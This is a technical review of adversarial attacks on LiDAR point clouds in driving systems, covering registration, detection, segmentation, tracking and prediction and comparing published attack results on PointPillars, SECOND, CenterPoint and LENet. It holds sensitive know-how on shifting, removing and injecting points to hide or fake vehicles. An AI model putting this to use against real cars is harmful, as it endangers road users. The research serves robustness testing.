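# How adversarial attacks on LiDAR data affect registration, pose estimation, segmentation, tracking and motion prediction in driving systems

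## What does a driving system compute from a LiDAR scan, and what can an attacker change?

LiDAR (light detection and ranging) measures distance with laser light. The sensor fires short pulses in known directions and times their echoes. Half the travel time, multiplied by the speed of light, gives the distance to whatever reflected the pulse. Each echo becomes a point with x, y and z coordinates, and the points from one sweep form a point cloud. Many self-driving cars use point clouds to find other road users and work out their own position. An adversarial attack on LiDAR data deliberately changes the cloud so that the car's software computes something false, such as an empty lane where another car is standing.

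The LiDAR sensor used for *nuScenes* (2019), a public driving dataset from Boston and Singapore, has 32 laser beams, turns 20 times a second and is accurate to about 2 centimetres. It records up to 1.4 million points per second, or at most 70,000 per sweep. A labelled object 3 metres away can contain as many as 12,000 points, while one 80 metres away contains at most 100. *A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception* (Kim and Kaur, 2024) notes that a pulse that never returns counts as empty space, even if a surface absorbed the light.

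### From the raw scan to a planned path

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical driving system as a chain of separate modules: sensing, localization, perception, prediction, planning and control. Autoware, an open-source driving system that researchers and companies use, has this structure. Its public documentation shows what each module passes to the next.

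The first job is to correct the scan for the car's own motion. One sweep takes 0.05 to 0.1 seconds. At 15 metres per second the car covers up to 1.5 metres between the first point and the last, so a straight wall comes out skewed. Mersch, Wiesmann and colleagues (2022), in *KISS-ICP*, write the correction for a single point p as

p* = Exp(sω) p + s v

Here s is the time from the start of the sweep to the moment the sensor recorded the point, v is the car's velocity, ω is its rate of turn, and Exp(sω) is the rotation the car has made by then. KISS-ICP gets v and ω by assuming that the car is still moving as it did one sweep earlier. Autoware takes them from the vehicle's measured velocity and an inertial sensor, according to its *point cloud* page. On raw recordings from KITTI, a widely used German driving dataset, this correction cut the drift of KISS-ICP from 0.91 to 0.49 percent of the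 distance travelled. With the correction in place, a false velocity would displace nearly every point in the scan at once.

The corrected cloud then goes to several programs in parallel. One is an object detector, nowadays a neural network, which usually groups the points into small cubes or vertical columns and outputs a list of boxes. Each box has a class, a centre, a size, a heading, a confidence value and often a velocity. Evaluators usually score detectors by average precision (AP). They gradually lower the confidence required to accept a box and plot precision, the share of accepted boxes that are right, against recall, the share of real objects found. AP is the area under this curve, and mAP is the mean AP over classes.

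Benchmarks define a correct detection differently, which can affect how severe an attack appears. KITTI requires the volume shared by the predicted and true boxes, divided by the total volume they cover together, to reach 0.7 for a car and 0.5 for a pedestrian. nuScenes uses only the distance between the boxes' centres on the ground plane and averages results over limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres. If a pedestrian's box is 60 centimetres deep, shifting it 21 centimetres along that side reduces the overlap to below 0.5, so KITTI counts both a missed pedestrian and a false alarm. nuScenes counts the same box as correct at all four limits. The box of a car 4 metres long can shift further, by about 70 centimetres lengthwise, before it fails KITTI's test.

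*nuScenes* also reports the average error in position (metres) and heading (radians), but only for boxes within 2 metres of a true object. Objects missing from the output don't count towards these averages, so an attack could erase half the cars in a scene and still leave the position error low.

Semantic segmentation assigns each point a class, such as road, pavement, vegetation or car. Many networks first convert the scan into a panoramic image with one row per laser beam, 64 rows by 1,024 columns in one common set-up. The score is mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, it divides the number of correctly labelled points by the number of points with that label in the prediction, the ground truth or both. It then averages over the classes with equal weight, so a few hundred bicycle points count as much as tens of thousands of road points.

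Registration locates the car itself. It takes the new scan and a reference cloud, which may be an earlier scan, a merged set of recent scans or a stored map, and returns the rotation and translation that best align the two. The classic method, Iterative Closest Point (ICP), repeatedly pairs nearby points and solves for the best alignment, without a trained network. Aligning the new scan with recent scans gives odometry, a running estimate of the car's motion, while aligning it with a stored map gives the car's position on that map, which most systems combine with data from other sensors.

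The common scores here are relative translation error, which is drift as a percentage of distance travelled; relative rotation error, which is the equivalent for heading; and absolute trajectory error, which is the gap in metres between the estimated path and the true one. KISS-ICP, which *Improving Map Consistency in Graph-Based LiDAR SLAM* (2026) still uses for its odometry, drifts by 0.50 percent on KITTI's training drives. Without a map to correct it, drift adds up. On one set of drives from the Korean MulRan dataset, a relative error of 2.28 percent went with an absolute error of more than 17 metres. The cars that recorded *nuScenes* used a detailed LiDAR map and kept their localization error to 10 centimetres or less.

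"Pose estimation" thus has two meanings in this field, and papers don't always say which one they intend. The ego pose is the position and orientation of the car that carries the sensor. An object pose is the position and orientation of something else, and it comes from the detector, relative to the car. To place another vehicle on the map, the software has to combine them:

object pose on the map = ego pose ∘ object pose relative to the car

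(The small circle means "apply one transformation after the other".) If the ego heading is wrong by one degree, an object 50 metres away is placed almost 90 centimetres from its true position on the map, and every other object is rotated around the car by the same angle. An error in one object's pose affects only that object. Registration can use thousands of points from all around the car, whereas the pose estimate for a distant vehicle may depend on a few dozen.

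Tracking comes next. Autoware's *Perception Component Reference Implementation Design* describes it as the association of detections across frames. The tracker receives boxes from successive scans and links those that belong to the same object, which gives each object an identity, a position and a velocity. For many objects at once, the basic score is

MOTA = 1 − (misses + false alarms + identity switches) / number of true objects

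with the counts taken over the whole recording. AMOTA averages a version of this over different levels of recall. *nuScenes* adds the longest gap in each track, on the reasoning that many brief interruptions may be easier to accept than losing an object for several seconds.

Other trackers follow one object from a given starting box and are scored differently. *An Effective Motion-Centric Paradigm for 3D Single Object Tracking in Point Clouds* (2023) uses the two usual scores, "Success" and "Precision". Success summarises how often the predicted box's overlap with the true box exceeds a threshold, across thresholds from 0 to 1. Precision summarises how often the distance between the boxes' centres is below a threshold, across thresholds from 0 to 2 metres. This Precision is a different measure from the precision used to calculate AP.

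Motion prediction takes the tracks, often with a map, and outputs where each road user is likely to be over the next few seconds. Researchers score it by displacement error, the distance in metres between predicted and actual positions, either averaged over the whole forecast or measured at its end. Small errors from earlier stages grow over the forecast. For example, if the forecast simply extends the current motion, a velocity error of half a metre per second puts the predicted position 1.5 metres off after three seconds.

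Finally, the planner chooses a path for the car, and the control module turns it into steering, throttle and braking. Kim and Kaur argue that an attacker can reach planning only indirectly, because it works on processed information rather than sensor data. This is broadly right, but Autoware's planner receives more than detected objects. It also receives an obstacle segmentation, which the documentation calls "more primitive than detected objects", and a grid map of occluded areas. A clump of false points could still reach the planner through these inputs even if no detector recognises it as a car.

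### Networks that detect and predict together

*Li-ViP3D++* (2026) notes that the modules in such a chain often pass on only selected quantities, such as position and velocity, and that existing modular systems have no practical way to stop errors from accumulating across stages while still running in real time. A predictor that receives only boxes, for example, can't check them against the LiDAR points. Modularity does let engineers replace one part at a time and trace a fault to its source.

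*MotionNet* (Wu, Chen and Metaxas, 2020) is an early alternative that uses no boxes and no separate tracker. It takes a series of LiDAR sweeps, transforms the past ones into the car's current coordinates, and divides the space around the car into small cells. Each cell holds a 1 if it contains at least one point and a 0 otherwise. Each sweep becomes a flat grid seen from above, with the height levels stacked as channels, like the colour channels of an image. A network combines these grids over space and time. For each ground cell, it estimates a class such as vehicle, pedestrian or background, whether the cell is static or moving, and where its contents will be at a series of future moments. To suppress jitter, the system sets the predicted motion to zero for cells it classifies as background or estimates to be static.

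Wu and colleagues built MotionNet mainly for objects absent from a detector's training data. In their example, a box detector missed a person in a wheelchair, while MotionNet detected the person and forecast their motion. With this design, a single alteration of the scan affects class, motion state and forecast together, with no tracker in between to smooth it out. However, the grid records only whether each cell is occupied, so an attacker who shifts points by a few centimetres has no effect unless the shift empties a cell or fills an empty one.

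Commercial systems have since moved towards "end-to-end" networks, which are trained as a whole from sensor data to driving. Nebot and Berrio Perez date the decisive turn to 2024 and 2025. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls the label overloaded and notes that many such systems keep considerable internal structure. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a design between modular and end-to-end. One network fuses camera, LiDAR and radar data into objects and learned numerical summaries, a second predicts other road users and generates the car's path, and a separate layer checks that path. Autoware remains modular for now, although Otsuki, Emmey and colleagues (2026) report in *Autoware in Construction* that its roadmap leads gradually towards end-to-end driving. Most published attacks target a single module or a single research network,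 so their effects on a system like Waymo's must largely be inferred.

### What an attacker can change

An attacker can change a set of points in only a few ways. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Point Sets*, tried three of them on networks that classify single shapes, and the same three recur in the driving literature. A coordinate perturbation shifts existing points by small amounts without changing their number. Removal deletes points, and injection adds false ones.

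The perturbation budget limits how much the attacker may change the scan. For coordinate perturbations, it is usually a distance ε, the farthest any point may move. *LiDAR-SHIELD* (Gkillas, Kapsali and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit for testing LiDAR networks against attacks, was tested on object detectors with ε set to 5, 7 or 10 centimetres. The removal attacks deleted 0.5 to 1.5 percent of the points, and the injection attacks added 300. A budget of 5 centimetres is more than twice the stated accuracy of the *nuScenes* sensor. The main difference from sensor noise, though, is that an attacker chooses all the shifts together, whereas noise moves points in unrelated directions and much of it cancels out.

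Not all attack budgets limit the distance each point can move. Some papers limit the Chamfer distance, which is the average distance from each point of one cloud to the nearest point of the other. A few points can move far without raising this average much. Zhang and colleagues note that the distance stays at zero when it is measured only from the altered cloud to the original and the attacker only deletes points, so they count deleted points instead. In segmentation tests, the limit often applies to values in the panoramic image and has no direct meaning in centimetres. An "ε of 0.3" in one paper therefore can't be ranked against an "ε of 10 centimetres" in another.

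Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the complete model, including its parameters, and can calculate how changing each coordinate would affect the output. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks this access but may be able to submit altered scans and observe the results, or may build the attack on a different model and hope it also works on the target.

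### How the search works

Choosing the shifts is an optimisation problem. Write P for the original cloud, δ for the set of shifts, f for the model and y for the correct answer. The attacker looks for the δ that solves

maximise L( f(P + δ), y ) subject to ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε for every point i

L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output gets worse. Only L and y change from task to task. For a detector, y is the list of true boxes; for segmentation, it is the true labels; and for registration, L can be the error of the resulting pose. The attack tries to raise the loss rather than directly lower the published score, because AP and mIoU depend on thresholds and counts and so provide little guidance for a search. The score usually worsens as the loss rises, but the two need not change at the same rate.

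The standard search method is projected gradient descent (PGD). The name comes from minimisation; an attacker runs it uphill. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the usual test for image classifiers. For a point cloud it goes like this:

1. Give every point a random shift no longer than ε.
2. Run the model on the shifted cloud and compute the loss.
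3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the coordinates. For each point this is an arrow in space that shows which way a tiny movement would raise the loss fastest.
4. Move the points a short step α along their arrows.
5. Check each point's distance from its original place. If it exceeds ε, pull the point straight back until the distance is exactly ε. This is the "projection".
6. Go back to step 2, for a fixed number of rounds.

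In one common form the update for point i, whose gradient is gᵢ, reads

δᵢ ← Π( δᵢ + α gᵢ / ‖gᵢ‖ )

where Π stands for the pulling back. Gkillas and colleagues ran 40 rounds on their detectors with α equal to ε/30. With a budget of 10 centimetres, each step is about 3 millimetres long.

Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five test images and got nearly the same final loss every time. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. Their evidence came from handwritten digits and small photographs. The conjecture may not carry over to LiDAR software, because that software often sorts points into cells, as MotionNet does, and the sorting step has no useful gradient.

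The damage from a PGD attack is only a lower bound on what an attacker could do, because PGD, a white-box method, does not always find the best attack available. Gkillas and colleagues describe white-box attacks as an upper bound on the risk, and in principle an attacker who knows everything can do at least as much harm as one who knows less. But on the segmentation network LENet, with both attacks limited to changing each input value by at most 0.3, PGD lowered mIoU from 64.7 to 38.3, while Square Attack, a black-box method that tries random changes and keeps the ones that work, lowered it to 19.5. Step size may be part of the explanation. In these runs PGD took 40 steps of ε/40 from the unaltered scan, so a value could reach its limit only if the gradient pointed the same way at every step.

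### Why digital attacks measure a worst case

Nearly all of these attacks use stored data. A digital attacker can move each of 70,000 points in any direction, adjusting 210,000 coordinates at once, and can choose new values for every scan. To do this to a moving car, the attacker would need to control the data between the sensor and the network. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues called a perturbation of every point "hardly possible in practice" and turned to deleting a few points as the more realistic case.

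Physical attacks interfere with the sensor or alter the scene, and both methods limit what an attacker can change. *Navigating Threats* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2024), a survey of such attacks, identifies sensor-specific constraints as the main difficulty. Much of this difficulty comes from geometry. A LiDAR measures distance along beams whose directions it sets, so a false echo can make a point appear nearer or farther along its beam but can't move it sideways. An object placed by the road changes only the beams that hit it, and hides whatever is behind it. The car and the object's surroundings may both be moving, so the attack has to work despite changes in distance and angle that the attacker can't control from scan to scan. Newer sensors also randomize the timing of their pulses, which makes it harder to place a false echo at a chosen distance.

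A digital test is therefore best read as a stress test. If a task holds up when every point may move 10 centimetres in the most harmful direction, it should hold up against any physical interference that moves points no further than that. A physical attack affects far fewer points, but a false echo or a misplaced object can shift those points by many metres, so a system could pass every test at 10 centimetres and still fail when a few dozen points are in the wrong place.

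## How much do shifts of a few centimetres damage object detection and object pose?

Shifting the points of a scan by at most 10 centimetres can reduce an object detector's average precision by 5 percent to more than 90 percent. The loss depends on how the detector sorts the points and how the attacker chose the shifts.

### From points to boxes

The detectors SECOND (2018) and PointPillars (2019) sort points into cells. SECOND uses voxels, small blocks that measure 5 by 5 by 10 centimetres in its usual set-up for KITTI. PointPillars uses pillars, vertical columns 4 metres tall. A few detectors, such as PointRCNN, work directly on the points without a grid.

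The next step describes each cell in numbers. As Zhang, Hou and Yuan (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of the Robustness for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors*, explain, most current voxel detectors simply average the coordinates of the N points in a voxel:

f = (1/N) Σ pᵢ

PointPillars records each point's coordinates, the strength of its echo, and its distances from the centre of its pillar and from the average position of the points in that pillar.

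A small shift changes the numbers inside a cell and, as with MotionNet's grid, can move a point into another cell. With voxels 5 centimetres wide, a 10-centimetre shift can move a point two cells over.

The network then combines neighbouring cells and proposes boxes, each with a confidence value. SECOND and PointPillars adjust template boxes placed at every grid position, while CenterPoint, a voxel detector from 2021, finds peaks in a map of likely object centres. Boxes below a confidence threshold are discarded. Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, put the usual threshold for planning software at 0.10 or 0.15. A car can go missing because its confidence fell too low or because the detector misclassified it. A benchmark can also count it as missing when its box is slightly out of place.

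KITTI's required overlap of 0.7 leaves little room for error. Suppose a predicted box has the right size and heading but sits d metres too far to one side of a car 1.6 metres wide. The overlap is

(1.6 − d) / (1.6 + d)

which reaches 0.7 at d = 0.28. A sideways error of about 28 centimetres thus turns a hit into a miss. Errors in several directions add up. For a car 4 metres long and 1.5 metres high, a box that is 15 centimetres off lengthwise, sideways and vertically already fails.

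However, if all the car's points moved 10 centimetres sideways and the box moved with them, the overlap would still be 0.88. An attacker limited to 10-centimetre shifts can do serious damage only by making the box move further than the points did or by lowering its confidence below the threshold.

### The same attack on PointPillars and SECOND

Gkillas and colleagues attacked both detectors, using scans from KITTI and from the driving simulator CARLA. They used PGD to choose the shifts. For removal, they deleted the points whose positions most influenced the loss. For injection, they placed false points in the most influential regions and then adjusted their positions. The table shows the percentage of its clean mAP that each detector kept under attack.

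| Attack | PointPillars, KITTI | SECOND, KITTI | PointPillars, CARLA | SECOND, CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts up to 5 cm | 33.0 | 90.9 | 22.8 | 89.1 |
| Shifts up to 7 cm | 19.6 | 83.1 | 13.9 | 82.8 |
| Shifts up to 10 cm | 10.6 | 65.5 | 3.5 | 73.2 |
| Removal of 0.5% of points | 80.3 | 83.2 | 90.0 | 95.3 |
| Removal of 1.5% of points | 57.4 | 68.0 | 80.0 | 85.3 |
| Injection, adjusted by up to 0.5 m | 75.8 | 65.3 | 93.9 | 78.5 |
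| Injection, adjusted by up to 0.7 m | 76.8 | 71.1 | 89.7 | 77.2 |

Shifting points harmed PointPillars far more than SECOND, and removing points harmed it somewhat more, while injecting points harmed SECOND more. Giving the injected points more freedom did not always strengthen the attack. Gkillas and colleagues suggest that the points then drift away from the places where they have the most effect.

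They also tried LiDAttack, a black-box method, on SECOND. It adds 20 points close to an object and improves their positions with a genetic algorithm, using up to 1,000 queries to the detector per object. SECOND's mAP on KITTI fell by about a quarter, from 70.4 to 52.5.

The gap between the two detectors under shifts appears in more than one toolkit. Zhang, Hou and Yuan had already run nearly the same 10-centimetre attack on KITTI, where PointPillars kept 7.3 percent of its clean mAP and SECOND kept 70.8 percent. The eight detectors they tested kept an average of 47.3 percent under this attack, compared with 62.5 percent after removing 2 percent of the points and 81.9 percent after adding 164 points. PDV, the most accurate of the eight on clean scans, kept a smaller share than the simpler SECOND, so high clean accuracy did not ensure robustness.

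To find out why PointPillars did so badly, they changed one part of it at a time. The width of the pillars made little difference, and the detector kept less than 8 percent at every width from 8 to 20 centimetres. But when they left out the two distances that PointPillars records for each point, it kept 64.3 percent, close to SECOND. A likely reason is that a small shift changes these distances proportionally much more than it changes the point's coordinates. Moving a point 20 metres away by 10 centimetres changes its coordinates by about half a percent, but can carry it from the centre of a 20-centimetre pillar to the edge.

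SECOND's good result is little evidence of what the detector can withstand, because the attack worked better when its shifts were reversed. A voxel detector averages the points in each voxel, so the gradient is identical for all of them and PGD pushes them the same way. The gradient also doesn't account for the effect of points moving into a different voxel. When Zhang, Hou and Yuan followed the gradient as usual with a 7-centimetre limit, SECOND's mAP rose slightly, to 103 percent of its clean value. They obtained the figure of 70.8 percent at 10 centimetres only by reversing the direction of the shifts.

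### How small a change is enough?

Random shifts of a few centimetres have almost no effect on object detection. In *Hi-ALPS*, Arzberger and Tavakoli Kolagari (2025) tested six detectors, including PointPillars and SECOND, on KITTI. They altered a quarter or half of the points on each detected object, using simple rules that require no knowledge of the model. In the mildest test, they moved the points in random directions by at most 1 percent of the bounding box's diagonal, or about 5 centimetres for a car, and no detector's performance fell significantly.

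With half the points moved towards the centre of the box, the detectors kept about 75 percent of their clean mAP. In the harshest test, which for most detectors meant deleting the outermost half of the points, they kept less than 50 percent. These changes were much larger than a few centimetres. Points could move inward as far as the centre of the box, so a point on the bumper of a 4-metre car could move about 2 metres. The experiment shows that a crude rule works without any search if the changes are large, but not that it works at a few centimetres.

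Carefully chosen shifts do damage at far smaller distances. In Zhang, Hou and Yuan's tests, a limit of 5 centimetres cut PointPillars' mAP by two thirds, whereas SECOND, when attacked directly, kept 95 percent of its mAP at 3 centimetres and 92 percent at 5. You, Xu and Demetriou (2026) found in *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* that PointPillars and SECOND rely heavily on a few parts of an object's outline, so an attacker can lower both the confidence and the overlap of the box by changing only those parts.

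Shifts chosen for one detector can lose much of their effect when the scan is rotated. Zhang, Hou and Yuan rotated the attacked scan by 22.5 degrees before passing it to PointPillars, and the share of mAP that the detector kept rose from 7.3 to 59.5 percent. When the attacker took the rotation into account, the share fell back to 7.7 percent.

Training on attacked scans worked better. It raised PointPillars' mAP under the 10-centimetre attack from 4.9 to 47.2 and lowered its mAP on clean scans by 2.5 points. Oddly, after the same training, SECOND scored higher on attacked scans (85.0) than on clean ones (65.6). The attack uses the true boxes to calculate the shifts, so the shifts may reveal where the objects are, and the detector may have learned to use that information. If so, part of the apparent gain in robustness would disappear against a different attack.

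### A second comparison, with the opposite result

Chandorkar and colleagues compared two pillar detectors, PointPillars and the newer PillarNeSt, with two voxel detectors, CenterPoint and the newer FocalFormer3D. They used nuScenes and Waymo's public driving dataset. Three of their attacks come from a method named IoU-S, which shifts, adds or removes points so as to lower

confidence = √(class probability × overlap)

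A fourth attack weakens the detector's internal features that contribute most to a detection and amplifies the others. The fifth is LiDAttack. The table gives the percentage of clean AP that each detector kept for cars on nuScenes.

| Attack | PointPillars | PillarNeSt | CenterPoint | FocalFormer3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts (IoU-S) | 90.0 | 79.8 | 34.5 | 61.1 |
| Injection (IoU-S) | 14.6 | 67.8 | 96.1 | 92.2 |
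| Removal (IoU-S) | 74.1 | 75.4 | 84.9 | 79.4 |
| Feature attack | 91.4 | 92.0 | 83.4 | 82.5 |
| LiDAttack | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.1 | 99.7 |

Here shifts damaged the voxel detectors and injection damaged the pillar detectors. Gkillas and colleagues found the opposite in both cases. The contrast under shifts was even sharper on Waymo, where CenterPoint kept 9.0 percent of its AP for cars and PointPillars kept 90.6 percent. On nuScenes, detection suffered more for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists than for cars, and CenterPoint kept 14.2 percent of its AP for them under shifts.

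The shifts mostly caused detectors to miss objects rather than report false ones. An attack counted as successful if a detector misclassified an object it had found in the clean scan, or if its confidence in that object fell below 0.15. Averaged over the four detectors, the shifts succeeded against 70 percent of these objects, compared with 48 to 50 percent for injection, removal and the feature attack. The shifts and the feature attack worked about equally well at all distances, even though objects within 20 metres have many more points than distant ones.

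Chandorkar and colleagues attribute the weakness of voxel detectors to memorising the exact point patterns of their training data. This is plausible, but the scores alone can't establish it. Zhang, Hou and Yuan's explanation for PointPillars is better supported because they changed the suspected part and measured the effect.

### Why the two rankings conflict

PointPillars, the only detector in both comparisons, kept 10.6 percent of its accuracy under shifts in one and about 90 percent in the other, so the choice of detectors can't explain why the results conflict.

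The data and the scoring explain at most part of the difference in results. nuScenes matches detections to objects only by the distance between their centres, so errors in size and heading that would lower a KITTI score can go uncounted. But Waymo's benchmark requires an overlap of 0.7 for vehicles, as KITTI does for cars, and PointPillars was just as robust there.

The strength of the attacks is harder to compare. Chandorkar and colleagues do not state in their main text how far the points moved, so we can't compare the losses in the two sets of results for shifts of the same size.

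In a further experiment, Zhang, Hou and Yuan kept the detectors, the data and the 10-centimetre limit the same, but calculated the shifts on a segmentation network instead of attacking each detector directly. This reversed the detectors' ranking. SECOND kept 48.1 percent of its clean mAP, down from 70.8 percent under direct attack, while PointPillars kept 80.2 percent, up from 7.3 percent.

Similarly, IoU-S's shifts may work despite the sorting step that protects voxel detectors from PGD, but may not exploit the weakness in PointPillars' distance values. Running PGD and IoU-S on the same detectors, with the same limit in centimetres, would test this.

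For now, the lowest score from any attack is the fairest measure of a detector, because a failed attack is weak evidence of robustness. By that standard, PointPillars and CenterPoint are both highly vulnerable to shifts, and two groups have independently shown this for PointPillars. SECOND's lowest score at 10 centimetres is 41.9 percent, from a variant of the segmentation attack. There is no good basis for calling either pillars or voxels the safer design.

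The two studies that disagree about LiDAttack tested it on different detectors. Gkillas and colleagues ran it only on SECOND, which Chandorkar and colleagues did not test. Chandorkar and colleagues describe a version that strictly limits the distance between the altered points, which may have made the attack weaker. Their conclusion that the detectors are robust to black-box attacks goes too far. SECOND's loss of a quarter of its mAP is evidence against it, as are the shifts calculated on the segmentation network, which required no access to the detector under attack.

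Studies disagree about whether denser scans help against shifts. PDV kept 61.6 percent of its mAP on KITTI and 84.4 percent on Waymo under the same 10-centimetre limit, which Zhang, Hou and Yuan attribute to Waymo's higher resolution. Chandorkar and colleagues found that Waymo's dense scans gave no protection. Both groups compared whole datasets, which also differ in their scenes and amount of training data, so neither comparison isolates the effect of density.

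### Detected, but with the wrong heading

An attacked detector may still find a car but get its pose wrong, so a detection score can't replace a measurement of pose. Chandorkar and colleagues measured the errors in size, position and heading of objects that the detectors still classified correctly on nuScenes, and heading was by far the most sensitive. Under the removal attack, FocalFormer3D made relatively few wrong detections, but many of its boxes had badly wrong headings. Under the feature attack, CenterPoint and FocalFormer3D lost many objects but placed the remaining ones fairly accurately.

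Simple geometry suggests why heading is so vulnerable to small shifts. A LiDAR behind a car mainly measures the car's rear, a surface about 1.6 metres wide. Suppose an attack moves the points at the left edge 10 centimetres forward, those at the right edge 10 centimetres back, and those in between in proportion. The rear then appears turned by about 7 degrees, although its centre has not moved. A detector also uses points from the sides and roof when it has them, so its heading estimate may turn by less than 7 degrees.

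Average precision largely hides heading errors. The box of a car 4 metres long and 1.6 metres wide can turn by about 16 degrees before its overlap drops below 0.7, and a box that faces backwards still overlaps perfectly. Waymo's benchmark offers mAPH, a version of mAP that weights each detection by the accuracy of its heading. Heading errors matter because later software uses heading to infer where a vehicle is about to go.

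### False and missing cars in recorded traffic

The shift attacks above assume that someone can edit the scan point by point. In *ATLAS*, Zhang, Panse and colleagues (2026) simulated changes closer to what interference with a real sensor can produce. They altered 195 recorded Waymo drives of about 20 seconds each and tested nine detectors, one of which also uses cameras.

The injection attacks inserted the LiDAR points of a real recorded vehicle into another scene, 15 to 20 metres ahead of the car and up to 3 metres to either side. They also deleted real points that the false vehicle would have hidden. The removal attacks deleted 90 to 100 percent of the points in a sector 10 to 60 degrees wide around a real vehicle. The attacks alternated with clean periods, each lasting 32 scans, or about 3.2 seconds.

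A false parked vehicle made of 500 to 1,000 points produced a matching detection in 32 to 54 percent of cases, depending on the detector. With 100 to 200 points, it did so in 14 to 23 percent. False vehicles that kept a constant distance from the moving car were detected less often, in 10 to 39 percent of cases with 500 to 1,000 points. Raising the confidence threshold would not filter out all the false vehicles, because most detectors gave at least a fifth of them a confidence above 0.7.

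Removing points succeeded more often. When the simulation deleted every point in a 20-degree sector, leaving nothing in the current scan to detect, the vehicle was hidden in 94 to 100 percent of cases. At 60 degrees, where about a tenth of the points survived, the rate was 50 to 77 percent.

CenterPoint mistook about a third of the larger parked false vehicles for real ones, but its overall mAP fell only from 65.7 to 65.2. Each scan contained at most one false vehicle among many real objects, so the average hardly changed, even though that vehicle was in or near the car's path. A small drop in mAP is therefore weak evidence that a detector is safe from injection.

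Both success rates use the 0.7 overlap rule, so they tend to understate the danger of injecting false vehicles and overstate the danger of hiding real ones. A detection 30 centimetres to the side of a false vehicle counts as a failed attack, although the car might still brake for it. A real vehicle whose box is 30 centimetres off counts as hidden, although the car would probably still avoid it.

Detectors that scored higher on clean scans were generally less likely to lose real vehicles under attack but more likely to detect false ones. PTT, the most accurate of the nine, lost the real vehicle in 50 percent of cases with the 60-degree sector, compared with 77 percent for CenterPoint, the least accurate. But PTT detected 50 percent of the larger parked false vehicles, compared with 32 percent for CenterPoint.

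Zhang, Panse and colleagues suspect that a common training technique makes detectors vulnerable to injected vehicles. To give a detector more examples, engineers copy recorded objects into other training scenes, often without checking whether something should hide them. Training on these scenes rewards the detector for accepting objects that appear where they physically couldn't, and an injected vehicle looks much like one of these objects.

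Their evidence for this is indirect. They gave one detector a component that estimates which parts of the surroundings should be occupied. With it, removal attacks succeeded slightly less often, but injection attacks succeeded more often in five of six settings. They argue that errors building up over time can't explain this result, because the component worked within a single scan. They consider the training technique a more likely cause. A direct test would train the same detector with and without the copied objects.

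## How does semantic segmentation fail under attack?

A segmentation network under attack still labels every point, but it can mislabel whole areas, for example by labelling a car as road or road as vegetation. Shifting points by half a centimetre was enough to halve the mIoU of Cylinder3D, a well-known network.

### Two designs, two kinds of perturbation

LENet, CENet, FIDNet and RangeNet++ label the pixels of a range image, which is a panoramic image of the scan. Bouras, Makris and colleagues (2026) explain in *Adversarially Guided Diffusion for LiDAR Range Image Synthesis* that each pixel stores the distance to the point that the sensor saw in that direction. An attacker adds a small number to each pixel. If the pixel holds only a distance, this can move the point only nearer or farther along its beam.

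Other networks, such as Cylinder3D and MinkUnet, keep the scene in three dimensions and sort the points into voxels. With voxels of width l, a point p goes into the voxel numbered

voxel = floor(p / l)

with the division and rounding done separately for x, y and z. (Cylinder3D's cells are slices of a cylinder around the car instead of cubes.) To save time, the network computes only where a voxel contains at least one point. The attacker shifts points before the sorting, in any direction. If a shift empties a voxel, the calculation centred there disappears.

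An attack designed for networks that process 3D points can be less effective against networks that process range images. Gkillas, Kapsali and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model-Based Purification Against Adversarial Attacks for LiDAR Segmentation*, attacked LENet, a range-image network, on SemanticPOSS, a campus dataset from a 40-beam sensor. Shifting the 3D points and then converting them to a range image lowered mIoU from 52.7 to 44.4, while altering the image directly lowered it to 36.5. They attribute the difference to the image's limited resolution, which blurs the carefully chosen shifts. This is plausible, but they give no distance limit for the 3D attack, so that attack may simply have been weaker.

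### LENet under white-box and black-box attack

In their LiDAR-SHIELD tests, Gkillas and colleagues altered range images from SemanticPOSS and SemanticKITTI, which adds point labels to KITTI's drives. The table gives LENet's mIoU.

| Attack | Limit | SemanticKITTI | SemanticPOSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 64.7 | 52.7 |
| PGD, limit on the image as a whole | 3 | 50.1 | 39.8 |
| PGD, limit on the image as a whole | 9 | 41.7 | 34.4 |
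| PGD, limit on each value | 0.1 | 43.9 | 35.5 |
| PGD, limit on each value | 0.3 | 38.3 | 29.1 |
| PGD, limit on each value | 0.5 | 34.7 | 28.8 |
| Square Attack, limit on each value | 0.3 | 19.5 | not tested |

CENet and FIDNet did about as badly as LENet. With a whole-image limit of 6, all three kept about 72 percent of their clean mIoU on SemanticKITTI. They differed far less than PointPillars and SECOND did, perhaps because all three take the same kind of image as input.

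The last row shows that the PGD figures understate the damage an attack can do. Every image that Square Attack produced in its 1,000 tries stayed within the limit of 0.3, so an attacker with full knowledge of LENet could have used the same images. The true worst case at 0.3 is therefore 19.5 or lower. PGD missed it by a wide margin, reaching only 34.7 even with a limit of 0.5.

PGD's small steps may be one reason. Another may be the segmentation loss, which sums errors over all pixels. PGD can keep raising this loss by making the network more confident about pixels it already gets wrong, which doesn't lower mIoU. SegPGD, a variant built for segmentation, gives more weight to pixels the network still labels correctly. Bouras and colleagues ran it on CENet with a limit of 0.12 and cut mIoU by 98 percent, although on artificial scenes that the network labelled poorly even before the attack.

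These limits apply to image values, not to how far each point moves, so LENet's scores can't be ranked against a detector's scores at a limit of 10 centimetres. The whole-image limit caps the square root of the sum of all squared changes. Spread evenly over the 65,536 pixels of a SemanticKITTI image, a limit of 9 allows a change of 0.035 per pixel. But the 2025 paper by Gkillas and colleagues also gives these LENet scores for limits of 3, 6 and 9, and it defines the limit per pixel, which would allow changes 256 times as large. Neither paper gives a unit. Range-image networks often rescale distances before using them, so one unit may stand for several metres.

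### Millimetres are enough for Cylinder3D

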